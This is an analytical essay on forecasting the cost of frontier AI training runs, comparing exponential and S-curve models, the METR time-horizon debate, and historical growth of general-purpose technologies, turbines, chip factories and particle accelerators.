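Only a few of these forecasts give a cost for a year that has passed. The table compares them with the highest cloud-price estimate for a model released by then or, for Metaculus, with the platform's resolution.

| Forecast | Forecast cost | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), for 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2 times too high |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022), for 2024 | $35 million | $192 million | 5.5 times too low |
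| Tournament experts (2022), for 2024 | $60 million | $192 million | 3 times too low |
| Epoch AI (January 2023), for 2025 | $380 million | $490 million | 1.3 times too low |
| Amodei (August 2023), for 2024 | $1 billion | $192 million | 5 times too high |
| Amodei (August 2023), for 2025 | $10 billion | $490 million | 20 times too high |
| Metaculus, first year to resolve | $128 million | $178 million | 1.4 times too low |

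The 2024 scores depend on how cost is measured. The $192 million figure is the cost of training Gemini 1.0 Ultra at cloud prices. Against GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million, the superforecasters were nearly right about 2024 and Amodei was 25 times too high. The 2025 scores are more reliable because both methods give the same figure for Grok 4. They also contradict the superforecasters' expectation of slow growth up to 2050.

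Carey, Lohn and Musser showed convincingly that costs could not keep rising at the rate of the 2018 trend, but predicting what would follow was harder. Compute then grew about fourfold a year instead of tenfold, which was still much too fast to be a plateau. A good argument that growth of 2.4 times a year must end is therefore weak evidence that costs will stop rising soon afterwards.

GPT-4 ended the pause within months of the tournament's close, which is a reason not to read too much into a flat stretch. Anyone who sees no new record since Grok 4 is in a similar position to the tournament's forecasters in October 2022.

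These lessons rest on only seven scores in the table, from five sets of forecasters and covering a few years. Epoch AI produced most of the outcome estimates and one of the forecasts. Carey, some of the tournament teams, and Lohn and Musser were all responding to the same 2018 trend, so their forecasts amount to roughly one test, in which growth paused once and resumed at a slower rate. No forecast for 2030 or later can be scored yet.

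## When does an S-curve give a different answer from a straight line?

On a standard S-curve, costs follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale until they reach about a tenth of the ceiling. Levelling off would therefore noticeably change the billion-dollar forecast for 2027 only if the ceiling were a few billion dollars. By 2035, the two curves can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The costs recorded so far are not enough to determine where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

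### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the cost of the largest training run at time t, and K is the ceiling on that cost (Farmer and Lafond use K for something else, the yearly spread). r sets how fast costs grow while they are far below the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

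At t₀ the exponent is zero, so the cost is K/2. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the cost is approximately K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. Long after t₀, the exponential term is close to zero and the cost stays near K.

Differentiating the equation gives the speed of growth in dollars a year:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Dividing by N turns this into a proportional growth rate of r(1 − N/K). At 10 per cent of the ceiling, costs have lost 10 per cent of their original growth rate. They are also 10 per cent lower than they would have been if growth had never slowed, because the same fraction, N/K, gives both the lost growth and the shortfall. With r = ln 2.4, or about 0.875, the numbers are:

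| Cost as a share of the ceiling | Growth per year at that point | Shortfall against exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.38 times | 1% |
| 10% | 2.20 times | 10% |
| 50% | 1.55 times | 50% |
| 90% | 1.09 times | 90% |

### The billion-dollar forecast with a ceiling

To see what a ceiling does to the 2024 projection, start from the same place, GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, and use the same growth rate. The time a logistic curve takes to rise from a cost N₀ to a target X is:

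years = [ln(X/N₀) + ln((K − N₀)/(K − X))] ÷ r

Dividing the first logarithm by 0.875 gives 3.68 years, the time unlimited growth would take to reach a billion dollars. Dividing the second by 0.875 gives the delay due to the ceiling. For a ceiling of $10 billion, the second logarithm is ln(9.96/9), or 0.101, so the delay is 0.116 years, about six weeks.

| Ceiling | Largest run reaches $1 billion | Cost at start of 2027 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
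|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | mid-November 2026 | $1.1 billion | $15 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $100 billion | four days later | $1.1 billion | $13 billion | $92 billion |
| $10 billion | late December 2026 | $1.0 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| $2 billion | August 2027 | $0.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.0 billion |

A ceiling of $100 billion makes no practical difference before 2030, but it lowers the forecast for 2035 by a factor of 13. A ceiling of $10 billion lowers the 2035 forecast by a factor of more than 120. The inflection points for the three ceilings, from lowest to highest, are in August 2027, mid-2029 and early 2032.

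If the deadline is applied strictly, the forecast for 2027 is more fragile than the table suggests, because the straight line reaches a billion dollars only six weeks before it. Any ceiling below about $9 billion would delay that crossing until 2027. But with a ceiling of $5 billion, the largest run would still cost about $920 million on 1 January, and outside estimates are not precise enough to distinguish that from $1.1 billion. The simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's random walk gave a 54 per cent chance that the largest run would cost more than a billion dollars by then. If the same shocks are applied to growth that approaches a ceiling, the chance is 50 per cent for a ceiling of $10 billion and about 30 per cent for one of $2 billion.

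The ceiling matters even less if the projection starts from Grok 4, at $490 million in July 2025. The largest run would then pass a billion dollars in about May 2026 without a ceiling and in October 2026 with a ceiling of $2 billion, both before the deadline.

These results depend on the logistic shape. On a Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, the growth rate falls by the same amount with every tenfold rise in cost, however far away the ceiling is. With growth of 2.4 times a year in March 2023 and a ceiling of $100 billion, a Gompertz curve reaches a billion dollars in December 2027, a year later than the straight line, while the logistic curve reaches it four days later than the straight line. The Gompertz curve also implies much faster growth before 2023, almost fivefold a year at the time of AlphaGo Zero. The record cost rose more slowly before GPT-4 than between GPT-4 and Grok 4,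 so the data show no sign of such a slowdown, but they are too rough to rule it out.

### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

Three equally spaced points determine a logistic curve, so the effect of a small error is easy to see. Suppose the largest run costs $40 million in one year, $96 million in the next and $230 million in the third. The cost is then growing 2.4 times a year, with no ceiling. Now suppose the estimate for the third year is slightly wrong.

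| Third estimate | Ceiling of the curve through all three points |
|---|---|
| Correct | None |
| 1% too low | $7.8 billion |
| 5% too low | $1.5 billion |
| 10% too low | $750 million |
| 10% too high | No logistic curve fits |

An error of a few per cent is enough to move the fitted ceiling from infinity to a little above a billion dollars, and the real estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of three or four. A logistic curve is only a factor of two below the exponential at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. The largest runs could therefore be halfway to their ceiling, and we might not be able to distinguish the slowdown from errors in the estimates.

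More data points from the early part of the curve help only a little, because they carry little information about whatever will later slow the growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling in models of population growth when the observations covered only the early and middle parts of the curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that S-curves often fit past data very well but predict the future poorly, unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point.

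According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, S-curve fits are also often biased towards a low ceiling, because a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. The review advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling, usually one that gives more weight to recent data. It also mentions the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before growth reaches the curve's midpoint.

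An S-curve fitted to training costs before GPT-4 would have badly underestimated what GPT-4 cost. In Epoch AI's table, the record was about $600,000 in October 2017, $4 million in December 2019 and $5 million in November 2022. A logistic curve through those three points has a ceiling of almost exactly $5 million, because the record rose so little between the last two. GPT-4 came out four months later and cost $40 million. For much the same reason, a curve fitted today would have a ceiling of around half a billion dollars if the year without a published successor to Grok 4 were treated as a year in which the record did not rise.

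### An inflection point called in 2025

This can go wrong even with a much tidier series, as a dispute over AI capabilities shows. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success, according to METR's fitted curve. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

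*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had earlier reported that its own logistic fit put the inflection far in the future. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not use such fits because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings.

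A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released a few weeks before and after June 2025, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been around three and a half hours. METR had already published a higher estimate in December 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) lists that original estimate as 289 minutes, or 4.8 hours. Its interval ran from 1.8 to 21 hours, so the measurement alone did not refute the curve.

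The early inflection is due in large part to how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, so missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by a tenth counts about ten times as much as missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon by the full five minutes. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on models released since late 2024, and over so short a period the middle of an S-curve looks much like a steep exponential. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues report a far smaller squared error for their curve than for METR's, but they say the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimise different things.

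They called continued exponential growth plausible and said their goal was to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They also acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. The conference version, *Position*, keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

### Alexander's reply and the later data

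Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that every exponential must level off eventually, but objected to the assumption that it will do so just when someone analyses it. His main evidence was a chart showing that the next model released after the Wharton team's analysis was far above their curve.

Alexander added two older cases. Year after year, solar power forecasts showed new installations leveling off, but installations kept growing. (He attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report.) In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at the same pace. Alexander concedes that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened.

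Both cases show that institutions can predict a levelling-off too early many times in a row. Alexander chose them as notable failures, so they can't show how often such predictions are wrong. The opposite happened with the compute trend OpenAI published in 2018, where growth almost stopped soon after publication.

On the METR data, though, Alexander was right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is above the fitted ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised o3's horizon by 29 per cent, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it only to about four and a half hours.

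Cotra's forecast is a second example of a cautious extrapolation that was too low. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with the middle 60 per cent of her forecast between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later she thought that was much too conservative.

The measured horizons then became too long for METR's test, which had few tasks longer than a day. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information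 that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about eight times Opus 4.5's horizon, or three doublings in at most a year.

Growth had not been slowing before that either. The doubling time on a logistic curve can only get longer, but with its revised tasks METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

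The series has its own weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters for the dispute because an inflection point depends on the units. If human time is an uneven measure of difficulty, the same progress can look exponential when measured in minutes and steady when measured in difficulty.

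The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems less uncertain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate of training costs also seems less uncertain than the costs themselves.

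METR's time horizons can grow exponentially on checkable tasks while progress elsewhere is slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those found at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The November update also suggests slower progress on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, Newsroom America reports.

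All these data measure capability, not cost. Developers can get more capability from the same budget by improving their methods, so capability could keep rising after costs level off. Costs could also keep rising while capability slows, because each further reduction in a model's error requires multiplying the compute. The METR series therefore can't show whether a billion-dollar run has happened or where costs will level off. It does test the fitting method, which failed within months even though the series has much less scatter than the cost data.

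### Does an unexplained trend last as long again?

Alexander also proposed Lindy's Law as a default for people who do not understand what drives a trend. Under this rule, a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. He dated the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gave it another seven years, and put the chance of it ending within two years at 22 per cent.

The figure follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least y more years is:

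a / (a + y)

For a = 7 and y = 2 this is 7/9, or 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance of an earlier end. The chance is exactly half when y equals a, so "as long again" is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula allows for a few extremely long-lived trends.

Cottier and colleagues' data covered a little over eight years. When those data ended, the rule would have given the trend a 73 per cent chance of surviving to the start of 2027 and a 43 per cent chance of surviving to the start of 2035. The estimate for 2027 is reasonable. But if the trend is still going in December 2026, when it will be about eleven years old, the rule gives even odds that it lasts until early 2038. A single training run would by then cost about $18 trillion, more than half of current US GDP. Even odds are too high given how much money is available. Alexander offers the rule only for trends whose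 causes are unknown, and we know enough about budgets to rule out most of the long lifetimes it allows.

The rule has had one miss and one easy success in AI, too few cases to settle much. OpenAI's compute trend was between five and six years old when the company published it in May 2018. Under the rule, it had an 85 per cent chance of lasting another year and even odds of reaching the end of 2023, but it broke well before then. METR's trend was seven years old when Ge and colleagues called its inflection point. Under the rule, it had a 90 per cent chance of lasting nine more months, and it did.

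The choice of starting date matters more. Ge and colleagues argue that recent progress comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. These models date from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. If progress from reasoning models is the relevant trend, it was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the same rule gives a 55 per cent chance that it ends within two years, instead of 22 per cent. The rule may also overestimate how long a trend has left, because people tend to write about a trend after it has become striking, which is probably later in its life than a random moment.

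### Long exponentials made of short S-curves

A trend can last much longer than any of the technologies behind it. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, which Alexander attributes to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop the next type of engine.

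A succession of S-curves looks exponential only if each new technology multiplies the total. If each one adds the same amount as the last, the total rises in a straight line on an ordinary scale, which is a slowdown on a logarithmic scale. If each S-curve raised the cost of the largest run tenfold and a new one began every 2.6 years, the cost would grow by an average of 2.4 times a year for as long as new ones kept arriving. Up close, this growth would look like a staircase. Training costs did something like this between 2019 and 2023, when an eightfold jump followed almost three flat years.

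Ge and colleagues built a model of this kind, in which a language model's time horizon is its basic capability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows a logistic curve. When they fitted it to METR's data, basic capability had its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

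The November update is therefore the first real test, and its results favour the exponential. The S-curve model could still fit these results, because it predicts a plateau only if no further breakthrough arrives. But unless its supporters say beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, they can explain any continued growth as the start of another S-curve.

Their theorem about such products also gives less support for long exponential growth than it may seem to. They multiply k identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum, and each curve contributes a slope of 1 before its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards. The total slope therefore starts at k and falls by one each time a curve levels off, until it reaches zero. Growth lasts until the final inflection point but slows throughout, because all k technologies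 contribute from the beginning. For exponential growth to stay steady, new technologies need to start contributing as old ones level off.

The cost of a run is also a product: the number of chips times the daily cost of using each chip times the number of days. In the 2024 study, training times grew by a factor of 1.2 a year. Runs can't lengthen indefinitely, because a model trained for several years would be outdated at release. If run length stopped growing and the other trends continued, the cost would still double each year, rather than grow by a factor of 2.4. The largest run would then go from $1.1 billion at the start of 2027 to about $285 billion at the start of 2035, a quarter of what the straight line gives.

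## Do general-purpose technologies follow S-curves, and does that apply to training costs?

The share of possible users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve. The cost of the largest training run is a different kind of quantity, and the record for comparable quantities is mixed. The largest steam turbines almost stopped growing in the 1970s, while the most advanced chip factories still cost more with each generation. Past cases give good reason to expect growth in training costs to slow at some point, but they help very little in predicting when.

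The argument from history has four steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.
2. General-purpose technologies spread along S-curves.
3. Investment in a technology follows its spread.
4. The growth of training costs will therefore flatten.

### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out three criteria in 1995. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) summarises them: the technology should spread to most sectors, keep improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and make it easier to invent new products and processes. Steam, electricity and information technology are the standard examples. Most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from ordinary ones in degree.

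In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) assess generative AI against much the same criteria and compare it with three older inventions. The light bulb made workplaces more productive as it spread, but gave no further direct boost once everyone had it. The electric dynamo let factories replace belts and shafts with motors, which led them to reorganize the whole production process, so its benefits lasted much longer. The microscope made research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

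Their evidence that AI raises productivity comes mostly from single tasks. In the field studies they cite, call-centre operators became 14 per cent more productive with AI, and programmers finished tasks almost 56 per cent faster. But they cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80 per cent of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings.

*Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) was more doubtful. It argued that language models fail a stricter definition, which also requires a general-purpose technology to be a single, recognisable technology. It also questioned whether models that work best on material resembling their training data would be useful across the whole economy. The concern about usefulness is much weaker now, and whether language models count as a single technology matters little for forecasting costs.

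AI can reasonably be called a general-purpose technology, but nothing in the definition implies a ceiling, and one of its three criteria is that the technology keeps improving. Baily and colleagues point out that continued improvement keeps moving the level of productivity the economy is heading for. The more AI resembles electricity rather than the light bulb, the less reason there is to expect a fixed ceiling.

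### Hybrid corn and its ceilings

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) is the classic study of an S-curve in adoption. It fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states, describing each state's adoption by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, yields about 15 to 20 per cent more than the older varieties. In Iowa, its share of corn acreage rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

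| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 12% to 88% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 7 | 90% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 8 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9 | 53% |

The differences made economic sense because seed companies entered the most profitable markets first, and farmers switched faster and more completely where hybrids raised their profits most.

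Griliches also explained why the curve should be S-shaped. The supply of seed could grow exponentially, but the market was "limited by the total amount of corn planted", and a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The S-curve comes from that limit, so the result applies only to quantities that have a limit.

He also estimated the ceilings from data rather than predicting them. He plotted each state's data on special graph paper and tried different ceilings until the points lay close to a straight line. Most states were well past the midpoint by then, so he had the data that forecasters of training costs lack. Even so, some of his ceilings may have been too low. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) expected the South to level off at about 70 to 80 per cent, well above the ceilings he had fitted for Louisiana (53 per cent), Mississippi and South Carolina (60 per cent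 each). He wrote that a ceiling "is not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it.

Four decades later, in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) recalled that he had not been entirely happy with a curve that depended only on time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried making adoption depend on profitability, which rose as the hybrids got better and cheaper. That model seems more useful for AI, because the passage of time alone doesn't lead companies to buy computing. A forecast based on profitability would at least show what has to change for growth to slow.

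### Electricity and computers

Electricity spread slowly at first, a point the economist Paul David made in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which recounts his argument, in 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

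Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electrical era from 1894, when the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up. By 1929 nearly 70 per cent of American households had electricity. Adoption then levelled off for a few years, while the country was in the Depression and power lines had not yet reached most farms, before rising again to almost every home by the end of the 1950s. Someone who fitted an S-curve in the early 1930s would have found a convincing but false ceiling at around 70 per cent.

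Information technology took longer than electricity to reach its fastest growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau put the end of the acceleration at about 1905 for electricity in industry, 11 years after its start, and at about 1997 for information technology, 26 years after the starting point they use, Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same intervals would put the fastest spread of generative AI somewhere between 2033 and 2048. Two cases can't support a forecast, and the starting date is arbitrary, but the 15-year range shows that the general shape of the curve is little help in predicting timing.

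Studies of many countries find that newer technologies are adopted sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure makes recent adoption look somewhat faster than it was, because it counts everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

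These lags suggest that AI will reach most countries quickly, but they measure only when a technology arrives, not whether its use later levels off.

### What happens when people use more of it

Economists divide adoption into the extensive margin, which is the share of possible users who have the technology, and the intensive margin, which is how much each of them uses. A household that connects to the grid to run two lamps still counts as one adopter after it adds a refrigerator and air conditioning.

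Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, tested whether S-curves still fit when the data include how much people use a technology. For example, they measured electricity by kilowatt-hours per person and aviation by passenger-kilometres. They fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,700 technology-country pairs and concluded that it described 3,507 of them (62 per cent) poorly.

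Logistic curves failed in several ways. For 23 per cent of the combinations, the data had too little curvature to fit one at all. In 210 others, the fitted curve implied that the technology had started to spread before it was invented. Another 1,171 combinations failed because the technology had no fixed ceiling, as with cars, computers, televisions and rail freight.

That last count depends on judgement, because Comin and colleagues decided which technologies had no fixed ceiling by considering each technology's nature and plotted data, without a formal test for each country. Leaving out the 1,171 combinations lowers the failure rate to 41 per cent, which is still high. Where a curve could be fitted, it usually explained more than 90 per cent of the variation, but Comin and colleagues warn that any two series with strong upward trends will match about that well.

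Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues got accurate forecasts from curves that level off, but they tested only mature technologies, whose use had already levelled off.

For the intensive margin, Fink and colleagues use a different curve, which Comin and a co-author developed. In simplified form it is:

ln(use) = constant + a × years + b × ln(years since the technology arrived)

Use then grows at a rate of a + b ÷ (years since arrival). With a = 0.03 and b = 2, it would grow by about 26 per cent a year after ten years and by about 7 per cent after fifty. Growth slows for a long time but settles at a steady rate above zero. On a logarithmic scale, the line bends and then straightens at a gentler slope.

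Training costs could plausibly do this too, instead of reaching a ceiling. They could stop growing 2.4 times a year and keep rising indefinitely at closer to the growth rate of the economy. For a forecast of 2035, the difference between that and a true ceiling would hardly matter, since either would fall far below the extrapolated trend.

### Citadel Securities' argument

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* applies the S-curve to AI adoption. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm, wrote it in February 2026 in reply to a widely discussed fictional scenario in which AI destroys jobs and causes an economic crisis in 2028. He objected that the scenario confuses how fast AI improves with how fast companies put it to use. In his account, adoption starts slowly because it is expensive, speeds up as costs fall and supporting infrastructure develops, and slows again when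 the remaining adopters have less to gain.

His evidence that AI is following this path is a survey of American adults published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The share who use generative AI for work every day looked "unexpectedly stable" to him, without the sharp rise he would expect if AI were about to replace workers. Daily use is a better measure here than whether someone has ever tried AI. But a stable share could mean either that the S-curve has nearly levelled off or that it has hardly begun, and the share doesn't measure how much computing each user consumes.

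Flight also proposes an economic limit. Replacing office workers would take far more computing than AI uses now, and the extra demand would make computing more expensive. Companies would stop replacing people once the computing for a task cost more than a person's time. This limit could shift considerably, because computing has been getting cheaper and models keep improving, but it gives a reason to expect slower growth that is based on more than the shape of a curve.

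None of this is a forecast of training costs. Two months later, Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that markets had underestimated how much computing AI would need. One of his examples is Uber, whose chief technology officer had reportedly used up the company's AI budget by mid-April. If the budget was meant to last the calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. A count of adopters would not show this, because Uber counts as one adopter however much it spends.

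Flight expects investment in AI to come early and the returns to arrive over decades. If he is right, investment comes before adoption, so an S-curve in adoption is compatible with spending on computing rising steeply for some time.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four quantities as one.

| Quantity | Example from AI | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
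| Share of adopters | Percentage of firms that use AI | Cannot exceed 100% |
| Installed stock | All the AI chips in data centres | Demand, money and electricity |
| Yearly investment | About $650 billion of AI capital expenditure in the US in 2026, by Citadel Securities' figure | The need for new and replacement equipment, and investors' willingness to pay |
| Largest single unit | One training run, such as Grok 4's at $490 million | What one organisation will spend on one project |

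Only the share of adopters is capped at 100% by definition. The other three must also have limits, but nobody can find them by counting the people or firms that haven't adopted AI.

Investment can even fall while the installed stock is still growing. Suppose the stock follows a logistic curve, and let S be its size as a share of the final level. Each year's investment pays for additions to the stock and for replacements:

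investment = r × S × (1 − S) + d × S

Here r is the early growth rate and d is the share of the stock that owners replace each year. Additions are largest when the stock is half its final size and then shrink to zero, leaving only replacements. The table uses r = 0.5 and assumes constant prices.

| Type of equipment | Replaced each year | Investment peaks when the stock is at | Fall from the peak to the final level |
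|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, such as railway track | 2% | 52% | 85% |
| Short-lived, such as AI chips | 20% | 70% | 18% |

The railway boom in Britain ended in roughly this way. Investment in new lines reached about 7 per cent of national income in 1847 and fell by more than two thirds over the next few years, while passenger journeys more than doubled between 1850 and 1860. After the fibre-optic boom, American telecommunications companies cut capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003, but internet traffic kept growing by at least half every year. In both cases, companies had built ahead of demand and investors lost confidence, so spending fell faster than it would have from saturation alone.

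AI chips lose value much faster than railway track, so saturation by itself should cause a smaller drop in AI investment than in railway investment, though a loss of confidence could still cause a large one. Judging by the two booms, steady growth in the use of AI would not protect spending on training, and a fall in spending would not show that people had stopped finding new uses for AI.

The cost of the largest training run is a company's total spending on research compute multiplied by the share that goes to that run. The share cannot exceed 100 per cent, but it is probably far below that. GPT-4.5 took around 5 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If OpenAI's total spending stopped growing and its largest run started from that share, the run could still become 20 times as expensive before it used up the whole budget. If its cost grew 2.4 times a year, that would take about three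 and a half years. No sensible company would go that far, because it would have nothing left for experiments, but the cost of the largest run need not level off when total spending does.

### How the largest turbines, factories and accelerators grew

The largest single machines or plants in other industries are better comparisons for training costs. Companies built them, much as AI developers do large training runs, because they expected each bigger one to bring better results or lower costs per unit of output.

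Steam turbines, which drive the generators in most large power stations, are the clearest example of growth in size levelling off. Chicago's Fisk Street station installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1903. Seventy years later, the Tennessee Valley Authority's Cumberland plant had 1,300-megawatt units, 260 times as powerful. Growth nearly stopped after that, and the units at China's Taishan nuclear plant, the first of which opened in 2018, produce about 1,750 megawatts, only a third more. Larger turbines had stopped being much more efficient, and the biggest ones broke down often enough to cancel out the savings. American electricity generation has more than doubled since 1973, so the size of the largest unit levelled off long before total output did.

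But turbine sizes had also levelled off once before. A 208-megawatt unit at the State Line plant in Indiana was the largest in the world from 1929 until 1954. The record then rose more than sixfold over the next two decades, so even a 25-year pause did not mean that turbines had reached their natural limit. The pause since Grok 4 is much shorter, at about a year.

Chip factories have kept getting more expensive. A leading factory cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The increase works out to about 11 per cent a year, or somewhat less after inflation, and partly reflects the higher cost of building in the United States. Engineers have long called this pattern Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, though since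 the 1990s it has been closer to every six or seven.

The chip industry could afford this partly because its sales grew, from about $145 billion in 1995 to about $630 billion in 2024. But the cost of a single factory also rose from 0.7 per cent of the industry's yearly sales to 3.5 per cent. This was possible because the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three now. Similarly, the largest AI training run could continue to grow after most developers have dropped out.

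Particle accelerators are somewhere in between. The beam energy of the most powerful accelerator rose from about a million electronvolts in 1932 to 0.9 trillion in 1987, when the leading machine was the Tevatron near Chicago. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached 6.8 trillion in 2022. A planned American machine would have reached 20 trillion much sooner, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and the expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion to around $11 billion. Physicists still wanted a bigger machine and knew how to build one, so the limit was what a government was willing to pay for a single project.

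| Largest unit | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam turbine | 1903–1973 | 5 to 1,300 megawatts | 8% |
| Steam turbine | 1973–2018 | 1,300 to 1,750 megawatts | 0.7% |
| Particle accelerator | 1932–1987 | 1 million to 0.9 trillion electronvolts | 28% |
| Particle accelerator | 1987–2022 | 0.9 to 6.8 trillion electronvolts | 6% |
| Chip factory | 1995–2024 | $1 billion to $22 billion | 11% |
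| Training run | 2017–2025 | $0.6 million to $490 million | 140% |

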